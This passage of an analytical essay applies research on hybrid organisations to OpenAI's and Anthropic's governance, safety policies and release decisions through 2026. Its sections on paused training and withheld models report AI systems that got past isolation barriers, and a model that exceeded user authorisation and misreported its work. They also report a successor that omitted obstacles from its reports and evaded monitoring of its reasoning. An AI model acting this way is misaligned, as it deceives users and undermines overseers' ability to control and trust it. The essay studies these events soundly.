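Karnofsky adds that the old policy created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause for years, so there was pressure to conclude in risk assessments that the model hadn't crossed it. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", because he expects burdensome rules with small benefits to provoke a backlash. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he helped METR devise in 2023.

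The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds public safety goals and regular reports on overall risk. Williams and Freund describe the main change as a shift in the baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

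Many critics saw the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider all such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, were also negative at first but concluded that admitting constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

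Anthropic and its critics can both cite the original policy. It had exceptions, and Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it, but a reader of the main text would reasonably have expected a pause. Both also appealed to safety. Anthropic argued that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind, while its critics argued that continuing without adequate safeguards was unsafe. Management had the formal authority to change the policy and seems to have kept the loyalty of its staff, some of whom defended the change publicly. This helps to explain why a large change caused no crisis like OpenAI's.

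### Control of Anthropic after its stock market filing

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. One April revision stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. A second April revision let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which made the limits of the trust's power clearer. The trust will elect a majority of directors, and the seven founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*) and would have to act through the directors it elects.

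The trust's majority on the board is conditional. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust chooses three of the seven directors and other shareholders choose three, in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. If the trust and the founders disagreed, neither could fill the deciding seat alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

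The arrangement protects Anthropic from ordinary shareholders, who will have little say, but it protects the company less from its dependence on money and computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's strategic business partners will hold shares without general voting rights, but a partner can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

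### Applying the test for a hybrid logic

For both companies, the secondary logic to examine with Sarkar and Faik's test is the public-benefit mission, including safety as experts judge it. The test excludes decisions where that logic could not have applied. This exclusion covers part of Anthropic's defence, because failing to meet an impossible security standard is not evidence of a company's priorities. It does not cover the pause, which was costly but possible.

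**Durability.** OpenAI's mission has lasted in form, since a nonprofit still appoints the directors after more than a decade. But its content has changed, because OpenAI gave up the profit cap and the promise to work free of financial constraint. On balance, the indicator counts against OpenAI. Anthropic has kept its legal form and its policy, and has given the trust more power over outside review. But it withdrew the policy's most demanding commitment after less than three years, when it expected compliance to become very expensive.

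The best evidence that Anthropic has integrated its mission into its decisions is that its classifiers affected engineering, sales and partnerships. However, this evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and Karnofsky, and the company itself describes the burden as reasonable, so the case shows only that the mission can influence decisions when the burden is moderate. At OpenAI, the board's decision to dismiss a successful chief executive is hard to explain if the mission was only for show, and three of the four directors held no equity that could have motivated it. The dissolved teams are evidence against integration, and the new safety committee's powers will count as integration only if the committee uses them. Records of delayed and withheld models are a better test of integration than a company's founding documents.

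In 2023, OpenAI's formal process for resolving conflicts between its mission and its management collapsed within days. The 2025 agreement sets a separate rule for safety decisions, but because the boards overlap, it is doubtful that anyone would enforce it against the company. To resolve conflicts, Anthropic has a named officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints, and the trust. The trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed depends partly on comparing the model's risk with the risk competitors already cause.

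Anthropic has twice relaxed a rule as it came close to applying it. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. In February 2026 it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under its policy, crossing that threshold would have required a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. By then Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risk of its latest model, which reduces the practical loss, but a company that can move a threshold when it is close to crossing it has no independent way to settle a conflict.

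OpenAI was therefore an unstable hybrid in 2023 and has since moved towards a hijacked logic without clearly reaching it. Anthropic is a hybrid in its daily work but has yet to show that it can put its mission first at a large commercial cost. A stricter analyst could call both companies hijacked, since commercial needs prevailed in the most expensive conflict each faced.

Dropping the pause pledge is weak evidence of whether a company is selfish or public-spirited, since either kind could decide against a pause. In the incentive model, a company that cares only about the world's safety would count all the harm to outsiders in L, the loss from a failure. But if its rivals continue, a pause by one company may barely lower the overall probability of disaster.

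Commitments that are easy to make are a better test of whether a company is guided by its mission. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither would have been much of a burden, so a company guided by its mission would have had little reason to leave them out. The trust's new powers over outside review are a modest step toward such commitments.

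### Whether research on hybrid boards predicted the conflicts

Under Besharov and Smith's framework, OpenAI in 2023 would count as contested, because mission and commerce were both central to its work and increasingly incompatible. After Altman's return, Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the boards of hybrid organisations often split into social and commercial factions. They found that successful boards combine members from both backgrounds and have a leader who connects them with one another and with management. At IDEES, a French social enterprise in temporary work with a structure like OpenAI's, the chair met directors individually, explained each group's views to the other, and regularly invited senior managers to present their plans.

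OpenAI's directors complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, so the board lacked at least the communication with management that Battilana and colleagues recommend. But their account concentrates on divisions within boards. A coalition of staff and investors outside OpenAI's board defeated it, and better relations among directors might not have changed that. Aspan's article, published during the dispute, came closer to the outcome. She expected the nonprofit to lose because it didn't have the money.

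Research on microfinance suggests a different remedy. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) studied 14 nonprofit lenders and found that the successful ones ranked their goals explicitly. Raynard also lists the lack of a settled priority between logics as one cause of institutional complexity. OpenAI's 2025 agreement sets such a priority for safety and security. Karnofsky's approach at Anthropic is closer to weighing safety against business costs, which is more flexible but leaves more to dispute each time the costs rise.

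OpenAI's founders could have learned from this research that conflict was likely, but not when it would happen or what would cause it. The small nonprofit lenders and temporary-work agencies it covered also had no investor able to hire their entire staff within a week, as OpenAI did.

### Rival explanations and missing evidence

The crisis at OpenAI may have been mainly personal. Any company's board can dismiss a chief executive it distrusts, and the official reason for dismissing Altman was a lack of candour. Institutional logics explain more of the aftermath, when the two sides relied on different sources of authority, but a simple power struggle would explain much of it too. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the board's minutes and messages from before the dismissal, to see whether the directors were already arguing about release decisions or mainly about Altman's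 honesty.

Later accounts can also distort the past. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a pause was never a core goal. He may be remembering accurately, but he is also defending a policy he wrote. METR's 2023 proposal supports his account, because it already suggested an exception for competition. But a critic quoted Karnofsky's earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay development "if needed".

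The wording of even official documents can vary between copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement on the day it was made, and in that copy the founders want AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now lacks the word "safely", and the reason for the difference is unknown. Researchers who compare mission statements should work from dated copies.

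Two companies are also too few to support a general claim, and they are not independent, since one grew out of the other. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it belongs to an ordinary listed company, with no nonprofit or trust above it. Anthropic notes that Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first policy, so a company can make such a promise without a hybrid structure. It would be easier to tell whether a hybrid structure helps a company keep its promise if all three companies faced the same costly safeguard and outsiders could see which abandoned it first.

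## Release records: what labs publish, delay and withhold

Founding documents and interviews show what a company promised and how it explains itself. A release can be a better guide to which logic prevailed, because it is a dated action that often required the company to give something up. But people use "release" for four different decisions.

A lab publishes research when it describes its methods or results in a paper. It releases weights, the numbers that training produces, when it lets others download a model and run or alter it on their own computers. It opens access when it lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface but keeps the weights on its servers. It also publishes safety test results, usually in a system card. Access is the easiest of these to reverse, because a lab can shut it off within minutes but can't recall downloaded weights.

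Professional logic traditionally governed research papers, because scientists build their reputations by publishing and expect peers to check their work. Labs have opened access mainly for commercial reasons, weighing prices, customers and rivals. Publishing safety tests began as a professional practice after Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards" in 2019. Regulatory logic is now starting to shape that practice too. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework still defines how it manages the most serious risks, including some practices that go beyond the law.

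Releasing open weights draws on the community logic of open-source software, but it can also serve a commercial strategy. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing loses little by giving a model away, and it may win over developers and weaken a rival that sells access. Looking at what else the company shares can help distinguish these motives, because a developer committed to reciprocity would also disclose its data and methods so that others could reproduce the model and learn from it.

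### From GPT-2 to the disputes of 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. Over nine months it released four sizes while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains this approach, called staged release. OpenAI published the full model after finding minimal evidence of misuse, but that finding was limited because people had only been able to misuse the smaller models.

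Staged release was a professional answer to the question of how to release a model's weights, and it depended on the company keeping control of them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version before the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, OpenAI withheld the weights of its main models and sold access to the models instead, which let it continue releasing in stages and also brought in revenue. Because both caution and commercial interest supported withholding the weights, that decision alone is little evidence of either motive.

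Staged release also gives developers power over their critics, because developers choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

By 2025 the main complaint was that labs were releasing models too quickly and explaining too little. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts may be accurate, since faster testing is not necessarily worse. Outsiders could not tell whether the testing had become worse without knowing which tests the company had dropped.

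Missing or late documents are easier to verify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. A norm that applies only to frontier models lets developers decide which models it covers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Edelman found a similar pattern in employment law, where organisations helped define the duties they were supposed to meet.

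The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more staff to approve publications. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect Google's competitive position. Labs can also withhold research for fear of misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but an embargo based on strategic value suggests that commercial logic had gained influence over publication decisions that scientists once largely made.

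### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These disputes concern individual releases. The best source for comparing companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself (including its risks and tests), and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports about their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

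| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Changes in method explain some of this. Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies could submit information they had never published before. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer under the stricter indicators, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. In one of the clear reversals, AI21 Labs withheld its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2025 after disclosing them in 2024.

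The scores show that commercial logic can favour openness. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may want documentation before they build on a model. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Open weights were a less reliable sign of openness overall. Among the companies that released the weights of their flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. These last three seem to release weights more as a commercial strategy than out of a general commitment to sharing, although fear of copyright lawsuits could also explain their secrecy about data.

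Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did. This similarity could come from shared incentives, but also from isomorphism, since these companies watch one another and hire from the same pool of researchers.

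System cards did relatively well at reporting risk and capability tests, usually including some results. But they often omitted the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can look more capable than it is.

The index measures disclosure, so a company with weak safeguards can score well by describing them fully. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the score partly reflects effort. The 2025 edition predates the restrictions and delays of 2026, as it covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

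### Restricted and delayed models in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the model had shown that frontier AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog techtrenches.dev, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If his estimate is right, this was among the most expensive acts of caution on record. But the estimate comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, and nobody outside the company can calculate what an earlier release would have earned.

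OpenAI restricted some of a model's functions instead of withholding the whole model. In September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools the model could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and develop attacks without human help (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). OpenAI began selling the model that month but limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). This restriction costs less than withholding a whole model because most customers never need the missing functions, so it is weaker evidence that professional logic took priority over commercial logic.

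OpenAI also paused training twice, both times after its models got past barriers meant to isolate them from the internet. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in August it stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, citing a document OpenAI published in November, reports that the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September.

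eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that safety monitoring under the new controls increased the computing needed during development by 20 per cent. OpenAI said that requiring stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training would slow its releases.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely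 more than a few months apart.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable successors. Anthropic had dropped the pause pledge from its scaling policy nine months earlier. A company can evidently delay without a binding commitment, but then it also decides when the delay ends.

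Anthropic described the delay differently to different audiences. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to investors because safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company relative to its competitors. The essay, published 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, presented the same decision as an example of responsible leadership. Both descriptions can be true, but a researcher might infer a market logic from the prospectus alone and a professional logic from the essay alone.

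Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because a major index provider was adding them. The rise therefore can't measure the essay's effect or show whether investors saw the delay as a serious cost.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-documented case of a withheld model is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but said on 28 September that it would not. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at completing long tasks without help, but in tests it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and misreported what it had done. The decision could be explained by professional caution, anticipation of regulation or commercial protection (avoiding lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation or trouble before a share sale).

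| | Professional caution | Commercial protection | Anticipation of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Soon after the test results, whatever else is planned | Before investors commit money, or when waiting is cheap | Before a new rule, an inquiry or a meeting with officials |
| **Wording** | Specific faults found in tests | Reassurance for customers and investors | Standards and rules for the whole industry |
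| **Who decided** | Safety researchers, or executives on their advice | Executives responsible for revenue, with lawyers | Legal and policy staff |
| **What happened next** | Release after tests show that the faults are repaired | Release once the commercial danger passes or a rival advances | Release once the company knows what officials will require |

OpenAI made the announcement one day before its annual developer conference, where it had introduced new products in previous years. A company that cared only about publicity would probably not have given up a new flagship model at that moment. But the next day, technology executives also met President Trump in Washington and signed a voluntary safety accord, and OpenAI was in the middle of its September training pause. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models,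 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The date therefore fits all three explanations.

In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and communicating what it had done. She described a trade-off between a model that gives up too easily and one that persists without permission. We would expect such specific language if OpenAI was acting out of professional caution, but the same faults would also make a bad product, because business customers do not want software that uses outside services without permission and then misreports its work.

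Jain also said that OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Holding models for customers to a higher standard than models for internal use could be a way to protect the business, since customers can sue or leave. It could also reflect professional caution if the main danger is misuse by millions of people, but that explanation is weaker if researchers fear losing control of a model inside the company.

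The evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it anticipated regulation is weaker. According to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a spokesperson said that governments had an important role in setting safety standards and that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. A company under political scrutiny would probably say this whatever its reason for withholding a model. OpenAI did not cite a legal requirement that the model had failed to meet.

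*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards to executives, who approve or reject them. A board committee oversees these decisions, but management makes the final operational decision, so the researchers' concerns could delay the release only if executives agreed. OpenAI has not published what the group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. Jain's prominence in the announcement suggests that safety staff supported the decision, but a company may also have its head of safety announce a decision that other executives made.

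OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement and two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until 2027. The postponement makes an imminent listing less likely to explain the whole affair, although a funding round also gives executives a reason to avoid scandal and then to show progress.

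The most informative evidence is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reported that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on such tests, so the company seems to have reversed much of the decline. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports, a fault similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

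If OpenAI's standard for release was that a new model must report its work at least as honestly as the last one, GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have fallen short in one respect. OpenAI may have judged this fault too small to matter, or may have applied the standard to an average of many tests. It may also have decided that skipping one release was commercially acceptable but skipping two was not. The published results can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI has not released comparable scores for all three models. But a company interested only in its image would have had little reason to publish the unfavourable results, unless it expected regulators or customers to discover them.

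On balance, professional caution best explains why OpenAI identified a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, and commercial conditions help to explain why executives acted on it. In the incentive model, the recent launches had reduced r, the profit lost by waiting, and the summer's incidents had increased L, the loss from another failure, so a profit-seeking company with competent testers might have made the same decision. To show that professional logic was decisive, a researcher would need a similar test result from a time when waiting was expensive, such as a month in which a rival had a better model and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

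### Delays and releases that leave no record

All of these cases share a selection problem. Outsiders can study a delay only if someone announces it, leaks it or has to disclose it by law. If a lab delayed six models but announced one of the delays and kept the rest secret, outsiders would count one, and that one might be unusual because the company wanted people to know about it.

The cases of 2026 became public in different ways. It was months before Amodei described the cost of holding back Mythos. Anthropic's pretraining delay first appeared in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so investors can be fairly confident that some delay took place. However, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. OpenAI disclosed its September pause within days but did not give its exact length until November.

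Undisputed releases are even harder to study. A safety researcher may ask for three more weeks and get only three days, and if nothing goes wrong the public sees an ordinary launch with a system card. Companies have more reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible than requests for delay that they refused. This probably biases the public record towards overstating how often companies postpone launches over safety concerns. Unannounced delays bias it in the other direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

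Some models may never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November that cites more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones, although neither company had announced such a decision. Inc. Russia, summarising the same report, adds that some researchers feared commercial interests would influence release decisions, and that outsiders could not assess the danger because the models' properties were secret. A company can also benefit commercially from keeping a model internal, because it can use the model to speed up its own research while rivals learn nothing about it.

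The transparency index has an indicator for whether a company publishes a roadmap of upcoming models. Dated roadmaps that also listed planned safety tests would let outsiders see when a company delayed a launch or dropped a test. Companies are unlikely to give rivals that information voluntarily, but they could file the plans with a regulator, which would publish them after the release.

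## Text analyses and publication counts

Detailed records exist for only a few launches, but AI companies and researchers publish thousands of pages a year. Researchers have counted the words, themes, and policy clauses in this material, as well as the papers on a topic and pairs of coauthors. Using these counts as evidence about an institutional logic requires further assumptions. If a company publishes many papers on false answers and few on addictive chatbots, an analyst might conclude that commercial logic set its research agenda. The analyst would be assuming that customers pay for accuracy and that the company publishes most of what it studies.

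### How companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tell the public about safety. They searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and collected 75 documents, mostly blog-style updates and opinion pieces. Two of the researchers developed codes (labels for recurring content), such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and tested them on samples. One of the two then coded all 75 documents. The team also coded rhetorical strategies, such as "Cautious Innovation", and compared the patterns across documents.

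The companies describe responsibility as something they share with users, governments and civil society, but they rarely say who is accountable for harm that has already happened. They present safety as a continuous cycle of testing and correction that cannot be completed before release, and compare it to safety work in nuclear power and aviation. They base their claim to authority on technical expertise, ethical commitments and expert committees. They also ask for regulation but want it to be limited. Anthropic wants rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

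De and colleagues did not code institutional logics, but much of their material fits the ideal types. Claims of expertise belong to professional logic, and invitations to work together resemble community logic. Google's statement that leaving some decisions to companies "would be undemocratic" appeals to the state's source of legitimacy. Profit and competition are absent from the main themes, but the choice of documents made this likely. The search terms favoured texts about responsibility, and the researchers removed marketing material. They also excluded Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. Investor documents such as Anthropic's prospectus can give a different impression.

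De and colleagues conclude that companies use the language of participation to strengthen their own authority and limit oversight. This is plausible for Google's position on liability, which would save the company money. It is less certain for Anthropic's call for "surgical" rules. Anthropic argued that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the regulation needed to prevent catastrophes, and a specialist with no stake in the company could believe the same. The text alone cannot show whether Anthropic made this argument to protect its business or to help prevent catastrophes.

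### One professional logic or several

Companies that base their claim to authority on expertise depend on what the research community counts as good work. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) annotated 100 highly cited papers published at two leading conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The papers mostly justified the research by qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 per cent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects. These values suggest a professional logic in which researchers judged methods closely and paid little attention to consequences. However, performance and efficiency also sell products, so the same words could indicate commercial logic.

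Research on consequences has since grown into two literatures. AI safety concentrates on controlling capable systems and preventing catastrophe, while AI ethics concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences or groups of proceedings. They selected papers that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its terms, counting "reward hacking" towards safety and "disparate impact" towards ethics. About 45 per cent of the papers used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms, and the rest used both.

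Roytburg and Miller then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, well above the half or so expected if people had chosen co-authors regardless of field.

Part of Roytburg and Miller's result comes from their method, which classified people by their papers, including those they wrote together. Writing a safety paper together moves both people towards the safety label, so their collaboration is more likely to count as one within safety. The researchers tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels, but this does not remove the effect. A better test would classify each pair of co-authors by the papers they wrote separately.

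51 per cent of the people in the network had used terms from both lists. The percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation has two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the people with mixed records or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice makes the field look more divided than a third, mixed group would.

According to the study's abstract, 5 per cent of papers are also responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities. The detailed results are instead about authors, and show that 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few well-connected people would therefore link almost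 any two groups in this network, so the result reveals little about safety and ethics specifically.

The preprint *Mind the Gap!* (2025) also reports that chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected if researchers were labelled at random. But such chains connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics. Ethics researchers are thus slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a safety researcher than to one another, which is hard to reconcile with the two fields being closed communities.

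On this evidence, AI research has one professional logic with at least two specialisms, safety and ethics. Both communities base authority on expertise and peer review, and they publish at many of the same conferences. They disagree about which harms matter most and what evidence reveals them. Safety researchers often attack a model to find its failures, while ethics researchers audit its effects on different groups of people. Co-authorship data cannot settle whether there are one or two logics, because people may share standards without writing together. Peer reviews would be more informative. The case for two logics would be stronger if reviewers from one community rejected the other's methods as illegitimate, and not just badly applied.

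The split between the two communities matters to companies even if both share the same logic, because a lab can sincerely follow professional advice while taking it from only one of them.

### What companies publish and what they leave to others

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability, using keywords and a language model. The model then put each paper in one of eight categories:

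- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

When several institutions had contributed to a paper, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit according to the number of authors from each.

Corporate work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which takes place before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. A separate keyword search covered areas where deployed systems could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers on these areas made up 4 per cent of corporate output and 6 per cent of academic output.

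Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a belief, influential in AI labs, that the gravest danger comes from the model itself. Their data cannot easily separate these causes, because alignment research can both reduce the risk of catastrophe and make a chatbot more useful. They note that this research helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. Companies gave safety and reliability a larger share of their papers than universities did, 16 per cent against 12. This is hard to explain if commercial pressure simply crowds out safety research, though the pressure may still influence which topics companies study.

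The individual topics offer a little more evidence. Research on accuracy, including false answers and coding errors, made up about 1.6 per cent of corporate papers and 0.8 per cent of academic ones. Customers notice such errors, so the difference fits a commercial logic. Research on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, which may keep users engaged, made up about 0.4 per cent of each group. The numbers are small, with 24 corporate papers on accuracy and six on behavioural risks after adjusting for authorship.

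Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between 4 and 6 per cent; without them, the high-risk areas make up between 3 and 4 per cent of output in both groups. Several of the universities have medical schools, which may explain their greater interest in medicine better than a difference in institutional logic does. Universities also lack the records of real use that companies hold, which may partly explain why they too neglect deployed systems.

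Publication counts also miss research that companies keep private. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and its later embargo on strategic papers shows how a company could publish less without doing less research. A company might study addictive behaviour carefully and publish nothing because the results could help someone sue it. Commercial logic would then have influenced what the company disclosed more than what it studied.

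### Frontier safety frameworks compared

Frontier safety frameworks are more informative than general safety statements because they are meant to say what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing such a framework, and four more did so later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Another METR page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

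METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
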